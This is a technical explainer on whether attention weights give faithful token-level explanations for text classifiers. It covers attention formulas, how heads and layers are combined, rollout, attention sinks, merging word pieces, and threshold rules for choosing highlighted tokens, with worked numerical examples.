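# Attention weights as token-level explanations of text classifiers, and the problem of flat attention distributions

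## Text classifiers, attention weights and what an explanation must do

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, or one of ten topics. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose internal numbers mean nothing to a reader, so people who must check or defend a decision usually want to know which part of the text it came from. One common answer uses attention, a component that gives every token (a word or piece of a word that the classifier reads as one unit) a share of a fixed total. The explanation highlights the tokens with large shares in a copy of the text, often those whose share exceeds the average. The method takes little computation, and the results often look convincing, but researchers disagree about whether the shares show what the decision depended on. Sometimes the shares are also almost equal,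 so the average is no longer a useful threshold for choosing which tokens to highlight.

Large language models have not made such classifiers obsolete. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, written for practitioners, Roitman (2026) puts specialised decision models at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision and models that generate their answers as text at half a second to five seconds. Roitman assigns jobs such as flagging spam and checking whether a chatbot's reply is safe to display to the faster models.

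### From tokens to a class probability

A classifier that labels the five-token review "the food was not good" as positive or negative first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A contextual encoder then rewrites each vector using the other tokens. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang et al., 2016) uses a recurrent network for this step. The network processes the sentence in both directions, so each word's vector summarises the whole sentence, centred on that word. The encoded vector for "good" can therefore also carry the information that "not" came just before it.

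The attention layer comes next. It computes one score for each of the n vectors h₁ to hₙ. In additive attention, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, a small neural network does the scoring. The classifier version is:

eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W hᵢ + b)

Training sets the matrix W and the vectors b and v. Tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying by v reduces the result to a single score eᵢ. Yang and colleagues describe their counterpart of v as a fixed query, "what is the informative word". The translation formula has an extra term for the state of the translation so far, because different source words matter for each new output word. A classifier produces only one output, so one fixed query is enough.

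The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

The layer then forms the weighted average of the token vectors,

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

and an output layer, with a matrix M and a vector d that also come from training, converts this one vector into class probabilities:

p = softmax(M c + d)

The following table uses invented numbers to show how the review might go through these steps. The fifth column gives the evidence each token's vector provides to the output layer for "negative" over "positive".

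| Token | Score e | exp(e) | Attention weight α | Evidence for "negative" | Weight × evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.00 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| food | 0.69 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| was | 0.00 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| not | 1.79 | 6 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| good | 2.30 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The products in the last column add up to 1.70, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85 for "negative" if we leave out the constant d. We can calculate each token's contribution separately because M c is linear, so applying M to the average gives the same result as applying it to each vector and then averaging. "Good" has the largest weight, but "not" pushes the output further, which would not be visible in a highlight. A token's effect at this step depends on both its weight and the content of its vector, so a token with half the weight could have no effect on the result.

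All the weights share one denominator, and their numerators add up to that denominator. So the weights over any text sum to exactly 1, and their mean is

(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ) / n = 1/n

whatever the model and whatever the text. For the five-token review the mean is 0.20, and "not" and "good" are above it. The figure shrinks quickly with length. Among the datasets that Jain and Wallace (2019) used in *Attention is not Explanation*, sentences from a sentiment collection average 19 tokens, full film reviews 179, and the hospital discharge summaries in a diabetes task 1,858. The mean weights for texts of those lengths are about 0.053, 0.0056 and 0.0005.

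If all the scores are equal, every weight is 1/n and the attention layer computes a plain average. Yang and colleagues point out that this happens when the query vector contains only zeros. They tested plain averaging as a comparison, and it classified 67.0 percent of one set of restaurant and business reviews correctly, against 68.2 percent with trained attention. A classifier can evidently work quite well with weights that single out no token.

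### One attention layer or many

The classifier just described applies attention once, just before the output, and gives each token one weight. The network of Yang and colleagues has two such layers, one over the words in a sentence and one over the sentences in a document. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models since 2017, use attention throughout, including in the encoder.

A transformer layer computes a new vector for every position in the text, and each position has its own set of weights over all the positions. The usual scoring rule is the scaled dot product from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The layer derives three vectors from each token's current vector: a query q, a key k and a value. The weight of token j for position i is

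αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / (exp(qᵢ·k₁ / √d) + … + exp(qᵢ·kₙ / √d))

where d is now the length of the key vectors. The new vector at position i comes from the average of the value vectors under these weights. Each layer runs several such computations side by side, called heads, and every head has its own queries, keys and values.

The standard example is BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google first trained on unlabelled text and then adapted to particular tasks. Its base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total, and its large version has 24 layers with 16 heads each, 384 in total. BERT adds an artificial classification token (CLS) to the start of every text and a separator token to the end. To classify the text, the output layer uses only the final vector at the CLS position, so the other tokens can affect the result only through information that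 reached CLS in the layers below.

This matters a great deal in practice to anyone who wants a highlight. Assuming one token per word, the five-token review occupies seven positions once the two artificial tokens are added. Each head then has a seven-by-seven table of weights, so the 144 heads of BERT base produce 144 × 49 = 7,056 weights. Each row of each table still sums to 1, but no single row represents the attention of the whole model. A weight in the middle of the network controls how much one position's vector contributes to another's, which is only indirectly related to how a word affects the label.

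### How attention weights became highlights

The practice of displaying attention weights began in machine translation. Earlier neural systems compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues let the network form a new weighted average of the English words for each French word, and they plotted the weights as a grid, with English along one side, French along the other and brighter squares for larger weights. In one grid, the bright squares match the French "zone" with "Area", then the next two French words with "Economic" and "European", in that order. The researchers offered the plots as an intuitive way to inspect how the words of the two sentences correspond.

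A bilingual reader can check such a grid, because "zone" translates "Area". Attention weights in classification cannot be checked this way, because the label "negative" is not a translation of any particular word in a review.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless used the same display for classifiers. They coloured sentences red and words blue according to their weights, and multiplied each word's weight by the square root of its sentence's weight so that high-weight words in low-weight sentences would stay visible. The highlighted words in their printed reviews included "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible". In a question about why zebras have stripes, which the network correctly classified as science and mathematics, they included "camouflage" and "predator". The weight of the word "good" also tended to be low in one-star reviews and to rise with the rating, which they took as confirmation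 that the network captures how a word's importance depends on context. They had built the attention layers mainly to improve accuracy, and called the better visualisation a "convenient side-effect".

That convenience explains much of the appeal of attention weights. The network already computes them to make its prediction, whereas the main alternatives need further computation with gradients or repeated runs with tokens removed. In the simple case, each token has one non-negative weight, which makes it easy to shade the words accordingly. The shaded text also seems to answer the user's question. In *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019) reproduce three versions of a hotel review, shaded by attention for location, cleanliness and service. They suggest that such displays could help to analyse a surprising output, but warn that attention is not a reliable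 means of explanation.

Others were less cautious. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues as typical of the field: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) cites papers from 2015 to 2020 that highlighted the inputs with the greatest attention to show a network's reasoning, and says that interpreting weights as "importance" was ill-defined at that stage. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) still give the intuitive interpretation in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, where each weight directly indicates how important a feature vector is relative to the others. However, the encoder has already mixed each feature vector with its surroundings, while a highlight assigns the vector's weight to a word.

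### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two standards for judging a highlight as an explanation, which much of the earlier work had not distinguished. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's decision depended on. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, or how well it agrees with what they would have highlighted themselves.

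A made-up spam filter shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose that all the spam in its training data came through one mailing service, which ended every message with the code 7731, and that the filter has come to rely on that code alone. It then flags a new message that reads "Claim your free prize now 7731". Highlighting "free prize" would be plausible to almost any reader but unfaithful, because the filter didn't rely on those words. Highlighting "7731" would look like a malfunction, but it would be faithful and would show the filter's owner that the filter needs retraining.

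Real classifiers can produce equally odd highlights. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Bai and colleagues in which some meaningless tokens, planted in every document of a collection, can look important for one class. It also describes a study by Mohankumar and colleagues in which punctuation received a significant amount of attention on several datasets. Such a highlight is plainly implausible, but it doesn't show whether the classifier depends on commas or the weights misrepresent what it depends on.

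Anyone who highlights attended words has to assume that the weight on a word faithfully measures that word's importance to the decision. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) states this premise and adds that faithful weights would concentrate on the decision-relevant words and so be plausible to people as well. Plausibility follows only if the classifier relies on the words a person would choose, which the spam filter does not.

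Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the program reached it. They also warn against evaluating faithfulness by whether an explanation helps its users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the predictions whose highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions even though every highlight was random.

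On their account, asking people to rate highlights measures only plausibility, and so does comparing highlights with a human-marked rationale, which is a set of tokens offered as the evidence for a classification. People cannot judge faithfulness by eye, since anyone who already understood the model would need no explanation. The examples that Yang and colleagues printed are therefore good evidence that attention highlights can be plausible, but weak evidence that they are faithful. Attention is part of the model rather than something added afterwards, but that does not show it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other. They also reject all-or-nothing verdicts, because any explanation simplifies, and ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

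The dispute over attention is mostly about faithfulness, or whether attention weights show why a model made its prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that standard attention weights largely fail to do this. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on which kind of explanation one wants, and that attention can offer an explanation without being the only one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

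## Reducing a model's attention to one score per token

To decide which tokens to highlight, we need a single number for each token, called the token score. In a classifier with one attention layer just before the output, the attention weights are already the token scores. In a transformer, we have to choose how to reduce the weights from all the heads and layers to one score per token.

*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) compares ways to reduce a model's attention to one score per token. We can average the heads in a layer, multiply them or pick one, and we can do the same with the layers. There are then four ways to get one score per token from the resulting matrix. With 12 heads and 12 layers, that makes 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 possible sets of scores for the same text and the same prediction. The most common method averages the heads, averages the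 layers and reads the row of the CLS token. For each text, Mylonas and colleagues also looked for the combination that agreed best with the human-marked rationale, which is a test of plausibility. The common method was often not the best by this measure. The best combination averaged the heads in only 27 percent of cases, averaged the layers in 36 percent and used the CLS row in 43 percent.

### Choosing a layer, and a row or column

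Each row of a head's table contains the weights one position gives, and each column contains the weights one position receives. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, average the last layer's CLS row over the heads and call the result CLS-A. They chose CLS because all the information for the classification passes through it, and the last layer because representations become more abstract with depth. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, provide some support for choosing a late layer. They compared BERT's attention before and after training on seven tasks, and the last two layers changed the most in six of them.

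A stronger reason for using the CLS row comes from the architecture. If the output layer reads only the final CLS vector, then the CLS row is the only row of the last layer that can affect the prediction, because the other rows produce vectors that are never used. In a text of 128 tokens, the average attention a token receives in the last layer therefore comes from 128 rows, 127 of which have no effect on the label. In the CLS column, which contains the attention each token gives to CLS, only the weight that CLS gives itself can affect the label.

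People may find token scores convincing even when they come from attention weights that could not have influenced the prediction. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained small networks to predict which tokens people would mark, using only BERT's last-layer attention. Mihaila scored them by F1, which combines the share of selected tokens that people had marked with the share of marked tokens that were selected, and is 1 for a perfect match. On hate speech, a network using the CLS column, which could not have affected the prediction, scored 0.503, slightly better than the 0.484 of one using the CLS row. On film-review sentences, the row did much better than the column, scoring 0.397 against 0.269.

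Column averages do suit a classifier that averages the final vectors of all positions instead of reading CLS. If αᵢⱼ is the weight of token j for position i and vⱼ is token j's value vector, one head's contribution to that average is

(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ = Σⱼ [(1/n) Σᵢ αᵢⱼ] vⱼ

The term in square brackets is the weight that vⱼ receives, and it equals the mean of column j. Bhan and colleagues likewise suggest averaging all the coefficients when the prediction does not depend on CLS alone. Neither rule fits designs such as MaxPoolBERT, which Roitman describes as taking maxima across tokens and layers because the CLS vector leaves out useful information that the other vectors contain.

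Two further options are harder to justify. The first is the column maximum, which gives a token a high score if any single position attends to it strongly, regardless of how the model then uses that position. The second is the diagonal of the table, which holds each token's attention to itself. Škrlj, Sheehan and colleagues (2021) use it in AttViz, the visualisation tool they present in *Exploring Neural Language Models via Analysis of Local and Global Self-Attention Spaces*. But *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that most of BERT's heads put little weight on the current token, so the diagonal ignores most of the attention.

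The main objection to using the last layer is that its weights apply to vectors in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, studied this in a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and ranked the tokens by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. They compared this ranking with the CLS weights in each layer, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the sixth. In the examples they plotted, the CLS weights above the third layer were almost uniform.

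Averaging attention over all layers avoids having to pick one, but Chefer, Gur and Wolf object in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that it blurs the signal and ignores the layers' different roles. It also uses only the CLS row of each layer, so it leaves out the attention between other tokens, which moved much of the information that CLS later collects.

### Averaging heads, or taking the maximum

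Each head has its own CLS row. The two usual ways to combine K heads are the mean and the maximum:

mean score of token t = (αₜ⁽¹⁾ + … + αₜ⁽ᴷ⁾) / K

maximum score of token t = the largest of αₜ⁽¹⁾, …, αₜ⁽ᴷ⁾

When each token's score is its mean weight across the heads, the scores still sum to 1 over the text, so a threshold set at the average score remains 1/n for n tokens. The maximum weights usually sum to more than 1, so their average has to be calculated separately. Adding the weights from all K heads highlights the same tokens as averaging them, because it multiplies both the scores and the threshold by K.

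Taking the mean across heads favours tokens that many heads attend to, while taking the maximum favours tokens that one head attends to strongly. Suppose one of four heads gives a token 0.6 and the other three give it 0, while all four give a second token 0.2. The second token has the higher mean (0.20 versus 0.15), but the first has the higher maximum (0.6 versus 0.2). *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* shows a film review in which the heads concentrate on different words. It also derives how head-averaged attention relates to gradients and LIME in a one-layer model.

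When heads specialise like this, averaging can remove the very differences that a highlight needs. Here are four heads that each give 0.7 to a different token:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Head 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
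| Maximum | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If each of four heads gives 0.7 to a different one of four tokens and 0.1 to the other three, every token's mean is (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.25. This is also the threshold for four tokens, so no token exceeds it. Taking the maximum instead gives every token 0.7, so again no token scores above the average. The maxima do show that the heads were sharp, because four heads with 0.25 everywhere would produce the same means but maxima of only 0.25. Flat scores can have other causes, so it is worth looking at the heads separately before concluding that the model's attention was flat.

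Choosing among the four tokens requires knowing which head mattered most for the prediction, and the attention weights do not contain that information. Heads differ in usefulness. Kovaleva and colleagues replaced the weights of one head at a time with equal weights, and on every task they found heads for which this improved performance, by as much as 1.2 percentage points on one task. Averaging the weights across heads gives those heads as much influence as any other.

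Mihaila's full method, ExpNet, keeps the attention heads separate. It describes each token with 24 numbers, one per head for the CLS row and one per head for the CLS column, and a small network learns to combine them. Its F1 was between 0.398 and 0.473 on three tasks, compared with 0.327 to 0.362 for averaged last-layer attention. But it learned from tokens that people or a language model had marked, so it was trained to give plausible explanations.

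### Tracing attention through the layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, tries to trace the weights back to the original tokens. A transformer layer adds its input to the output of its attention step, so each position keeps some of its own content. Rollout represents this with an identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If Wₗ is the head-averaged table of layer l, then

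Aₗ = 0.5 Wₗ + 0.5 I

and for a model with m layers

R = Aₘ Aₘ₋₁ … A₁

The token scores are the CLS row of R. For each token, the matrix product multiplies the weights along every path up to CLS and adds the results. Each row of R still sums to 1.

Rollout can rank tokens differently from last-layer attention, as in a two-layer model with three positions, CLS, "not" and "good". In the first layer, "good" gives an attention weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself, and the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, CLS gives 0.8 to "good" and 0.2 to "not", so the last-layer row would highlight "good". For rollout, the second-layer CLS row becomes 0.5 for CLS, 0.1 for "not" and 0.4 for "good", and the first-layer row of "good" becomes 0.4 for "not" and 0.6 for "good". The score of "not" is then 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.26, and the score of "good" is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. "Not"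 scores slightly higher because much of what CLS took from the position of "good" had come from "not".

In the verb experiment, rollout raised the sixth layer's correlation with the replacement ranking from 0.29 to 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each token to CLS. It reached a correlation of 0.70, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, while rollout's grows with the square.

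The gain did not carry over to sentiment. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with a gradient-based ranking on 100 film-review sentences and found correlations of 0.09 for last-layer attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. When Mihaila compared rollout with human marks on sentences from the same collection, its F1 was 0.133, below averaged last-layer attention (0.327) and random marking (0.258). On the other two tasks, rollout's F1 was within 0.01 of last-layer attention's.

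Rollout leaves out the value vectors and all the computation between attention steps, and the equal split between Wₗ and I is an assumption. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden vectors change. Chefer and colleagues add that irrelevant tokens often get high scores, and that the scores are the same whichever class one wants to explain. The CLS row and any other score made from attention weights alone also have this lack of class specificity. For a BERT-style sentiment classifier, the last-layer CLS row is the better starting point, with rollout as a check on whether the same tokens are highlighted when the layers are combined differently.

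### Special tokens and attention sinks

The scores still include the artificial tokens, which often receive most of the weight. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long with two copies of the separator token, SEP. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of the attention, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would get if attention were even. Training BERT for classification does not remove the pattern. Kovaleva and colleagues found that in the last-layer CLS row, SEP received the most attention on most tasks, and punctuation did on the rest.

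Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to SEP when its function doesn't apply to the current word. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that are not nouns it mostly attends to SEP. They also found that from the fifth layer on, small changes in the attention to SEP had little effect on BERT's output. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed how a large weight can have little effect. They measured the length of the transformed vector that each weight multiplies, and for SEP the correlation between weight and length was −0.69. Large weights tended to multiply short vectors, which add little to the sum.

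Researchers now call a token an attention sink if it attracts a lot of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks. A common explanation is that the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so some tokens must receive attention even when none are relevant.

Sinks can make the average threshold useless. Suppose a text has ten positions, and two special tokens have weights of 0.35 each. The other eight positions are words, one with a weight of 0.09 and seven with 0.03 each. The threshold is 1/10 = 0.10, so only the special tokens exceed it and the reader sees no highlighted word. If we drop the special tokens and divide the remaining weights by their sum, 0.30, the first word has 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30 and the others have 0.10. The threshold for eight words is 1/8 = 0.125, which only the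 first word exceeds. If we dropped the special tokens but left the weights and threshold unchanged, the first word would still not be highlighted.

Dropping SEP and renormalising the remaining weights can change the ranking of the words if it is done within each head, but not if it is done after the heads have been combined. Suppose head A gives 0.90 to SEP, 0.08 to word X and 0.02 to word Y, while head B gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Averaging the heads and then dropping SEP gives X 0.38 and Y 0.62. Dropping SEP within each head and then averaging gives X 0.57 and Y 0.43. If attention to SEP means that a head is idle, averaging first is better, because the second method gives head A's small remaining weights as much influence as head B's larger ones.

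Dropping special tokens is common, and Chefer and colleagues do it too. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cautions that conclusions from the remaining words are not warranted if attention to the special tokens matters for the prediction. This caution applies more strongly to CLS than to SEP, because the CLS vector collects information from the words in every earlier layer. Dropping its weight discards that information, and the renormalised scores don't show the loss.

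Kobayashi and colleagues instead multiply each weight by the length of its vector, which shrinks the scores of special tokens without removing them. This also lowers the scores of very common words, because rarer words had longer vectors in BERT (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank). Attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency (0.06), so a score based only on weights misses most of BERT's downweighting of words like "the". However, a vector's length does not indicate which label the vector supports.

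The share of attention that special tokens receive varies so widely that it is best to measure it for each classifier. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) reports very low attention to both CLS and SEP when the input is program code. Some recent language models, such as Qwen3-Next, have gates that reduce sinks, according to Su and colleagues. Most large language models are decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and their sink is usually the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compares models trained with and without an artificial start token. The paper's sink measure was about 91 percent with the start token and about 65 percent without it, when the sink formed on whatever token came first. A classifier built on a model trained without a start token may therefore highlight the first word of every text regardless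 of its meaning, and deleting special tokens will not fix that. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout on a decoder is also biased towards early tokens unless one corrects for how many tokens each position can attend to.

### Merging word pieces

BERT splits words that are not in its vocabulary into pieces, which affected about 8 percent of words in the text Clark and colleagues used. Readers expect whole words, so the pieces' scores have to be merged by sum, mean or maximum. Clark and colleagues sum the attention to a split word's pieces and average the attention from them, so the attention from each word still adds up to 1.

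The choice can decide whether a word is highlighted. Suppose a ten-word review includes "unwatchable", split into three pieces with scores of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.04, and the other nine words share 0.79:

| Rule | Score of "unwatchable" | Mean score of the ten words | Highlighted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.21 | 0.100 | Yes |
| Maximum | 0.12 | 0.091 | Yes |
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.086 | No |

The sum favours words with many pieces, which tend to be long or rare. If attention were completely flat, each of the review's twelve tokens would score 1/12, or 0.083. Summing would give "unwatchable" 0.25 and every other word 0.083. With a threshold of 0.10, only "unwatchable" would be highlighted, because the tokenizer split it into three pieces, even though the model attended equally to all twelve tokens. The sum would also favour names, technical terms and misspellings in this way.

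With flat attention, the mean and the maximum both give every word 0.083, so neither highlights anything. When scores vary, the maximum slightly favors split words, because a word in three pieces has three chances of a high score. The mean can instead hide a word whose weight falls on a single piece. The sum is the right choice for reporting a word's share of the attention. For highlighting words above the average, the maximum is a reasonable default if someone checks whether split words are highlighted suspiciously often.

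The same problem arises with longer units such as sentences. Mylonas and colleagues score a sentence by the mean of its tokens' scores, because a sum would favour long sentences.

### What to report with the scores

The description "We highlighted the words with the highest attention" omits details that another person needs to reproduce a highlight. They need to know the exact trained model and its tokenizer, how texts over the length limit are handled, and which position or positions the output layer reads. They also need the layer, the row or column of the attention matrix, the rule for combining heads and, for rollout, the weight of the identity matrix.

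The order of the remaining steps matters as much as the steps themselves, so the description should say whether special tokens and punctuation were dropped before or after the heads were combined, whether the scores were renormalised, and whether word pieces were merged before or after the threshold was applied. For a BERT classifier, the full list of steps could read: "last layer, CLS row, mean of 12 heads; CLS and SEP then removed and the rest renormalised; word score is the maximum over pieces; threshold is the mean word score". The description should also give the share of attention that the removed tokens received. In the ten-position example that share was 70 percent, so the word with a renormalised score of 0.30 had received only 9 percent of the attention.

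## Choosing the threshold that turns scores into highlights

Once every token has a score, someone still has to decide how high a score must be for the token to appear in colour. Suppose a classifier with one attention layer labels the review "the plot was thin but acting superb throughout" as positive, with these invented weights:

| the | plot | was | thin | but | acting | superb | throughout |
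|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The weights sum to 1, so their mean is 1/8, or 0.125. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean, is about 0.133. Seven possible rules produce three different highlights:

| Rule | Cut-off for this review | Highlighted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average threshold | 0.125 | thin, superb |
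| Two highest scores (top-2) | none | thin, superb |
| Median | 0.075 | plot, thin, acting, superb |
| Mean plus 1.5 standard deviations | 0.325 | superb |
| Fixed cut-off | 0.10 | thin, superb |
| Cut-off tuned to find expressions of uncertainty | 0.32 | superb |
| Cut-off tuned to find grammatical errors | 0.08 | plot, thin, acting, superb |

The classifier and its weights are the same in every row. A reader who sees only "superb" highlighted will think the review is pure praise, while one who also sees "thin" highlighted learns that the criticism received a fifth of the attention.

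### The number of tokens and the length of the text

Using top-2 means deciding in advance that exactly two tokens matter in every text. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) object that a fixed number can exclude a token that scores almost as high as the last one included, or include tokens with low scores. The example has the first problem with top-3, because "plot" and "acting" tie for third place. Mihaila broke such ties by choosing the earlier token, which would highlight "plot" only because it comes first.

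A fixed number also does not adjust for length. Two tokens are a quarter of this review but about a thousandth of a 1,858-token discharge summary. A fixed share selects more tokens from longer texts. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) compares clinicians' rationales with the tokens above the 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles of attention, which would be about 186, 93 and 37 tokens in a discharge summary of that length. A cut-off at the median selects half the tokens. *Progress Notes Classification and Keyword Extraction using Attention-based Deep Learning Models* (2019) takes a percentile of each weight's distance from the largest weight. Subtracting every weight from the same number only reverses their order, so a cut-off on those distances also selects a fixed share.

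A fixed cut-off such as 0.10 lets the number of highlighted tokens vary, but it fails on long texts. Attention weights sum to 1, so at most nine tokens can exceed 0.10, however long the text is. Suppose the eight-token sentence is part of a 40-token review and receives a fifth of the total attention. The weight of "superb" falls to 0.09 and that of "thin" to 0.04, so the fixed cut-off highlights neither. The average threshold also falls, to 1/40 or 0.025, so both words still pass.

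This adjustment to length is the main advantage of the average threshold. Users also don't have to decide how many tokens matter, because the threshold highlights few tokens when attention is concentrated and more when it is spread out. In long texts, though, it can highlight too many tokens to be useful, because a text with the same mix of weights and ten times as many tokens has ten times as many highlights.

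Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens highlight fewer tokens by selecting only those whose scores are above the mean and higher than the scores of both neighbours. In the example, "thin" and "superb" meet both conditions. They tested the rule on a DistilBERT model, a smaller version of BERT, using scores from six gradient-based and word-removal methods instead of attention. The texts averaged 21 tokens, and people had marked an average of 4 (standard deviation 3). The rule selected an average of 4.5 to 7.3 tokens, depending on the method.

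The same researchers tried other cut-offs in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), keeping the condition about neighbours. They applied them to LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. A cut-off at the median selected 7.1 tokens per text, compared with 5.3 at the mean, 2.2 at one standard deviation above the mean and 1.2 at two. For short texts, the mean gives about as many highlights as people would make, at least with those methods.

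Requiring a token to score higher than its neighbours also breaks up phrases, because at most one word in "superb acting" can be highlighted. Some evidence favours keeping phrases whole. *ToxiTrace* (2026), a study of toxic Chinese text, switched from selecting the top 15 percent of tokens to selecting continuous passages, which greatly improved the same model's agreement with the passages people had marked.

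A threshold of 1.5 standard deviations above the mean selects only outliers. It adjusts to text length, but it is strict. By a general inequality, no more than 4 in 13 values can lie that far above the mean, and in a text of three tokens none can. One very large weight can also raise the threshold enough to exclude another large one. In the example, "superb" does this to "thin". Without "superb", "thin" would be 2.2 standard deviations above the mean of the remaining seven tokens.

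If people have marked the relevant tokens in some texts, we can instead try many cut-offs and keep the one that agrees best with their marks. Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) did this in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* for single attention heads of RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. The best cut-off was 0.32 for expressions of uncertainty and 0.08 for grammatical errors, the two values in the table above. For LIME's scores, the best cut-offs ranged from 0.001 to 0.2. A tuned cut-off therefore works well only on texts similar to those used for tuning, and it still doesn't adjust for text length.

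A threshold rule tuned for one classifier can look strange outside it. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Salemi, Sabri and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry in a competition on finding toxic passages. Its attention-based model did best when it kept words in the top 75 percent of attention scores, provided that the score was at least 0.0001. The average weight in a 35-word comment, the typical length in the data, is about 0.029, nearly 300 times that minimum. Such a low minimum could still be useful because the attention layer put most of its weight on a single word and very little on the others. This concentration also made longer passages harder to find, and the method found 78 percent of one-word toxic passages but only 16 percent of longer ones in full.

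Tuning the threshold on human marks also makes highlights more plausible without making them more faithful. If a spam filter relies on a code that people never mark, the tuning favours whichever threshold leaves the code out.

### Why the average threshold always highlights something

The average threshold, 1/n for a text with n tokens, highlights at least one token unless all the weights are equal. Softmax weights sum to 1, so if none exceeds 1/n, every one must equal 1/n. Exact equality almost never occurs in a trained classifier, and even tiny differences produce highlights. For example, if seven weights are 0.126 and one is 0.118, the rule highlights seven tokens.

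The average threshold therefore cannot show that no token stands out. This limitation comes from the weights, because adding the same constant c to every raw score multiplies each exp(eᵢ) by exp(c), which then cancels in the softmax. For example, a two-token text with raw scores of −5 and −3 gets the same weights, 0.12 and 0.88, as one with raw scores of 2 and 4. The weights compare the tokens of one text with each other and don't show whether all the raw scores were low. Top-k and percentile rules have the same problem.

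Bujel and colleagues give an example from their uncertainty task in which certain immune cells "have been shown to mediate allergic diseases". The sentence expresses no uncertainty, but the attention head gives a weight of 0.67 to "shown" and 0.10 to the full stop. The mean weight in a sentence of 25 tokens is 0.04, so the average threshold would highlight both tokens, and even the tuned cut-off of 0.32 highlights "shown". Bujel and colleagues suspect this happens because the weights must sum to 1.

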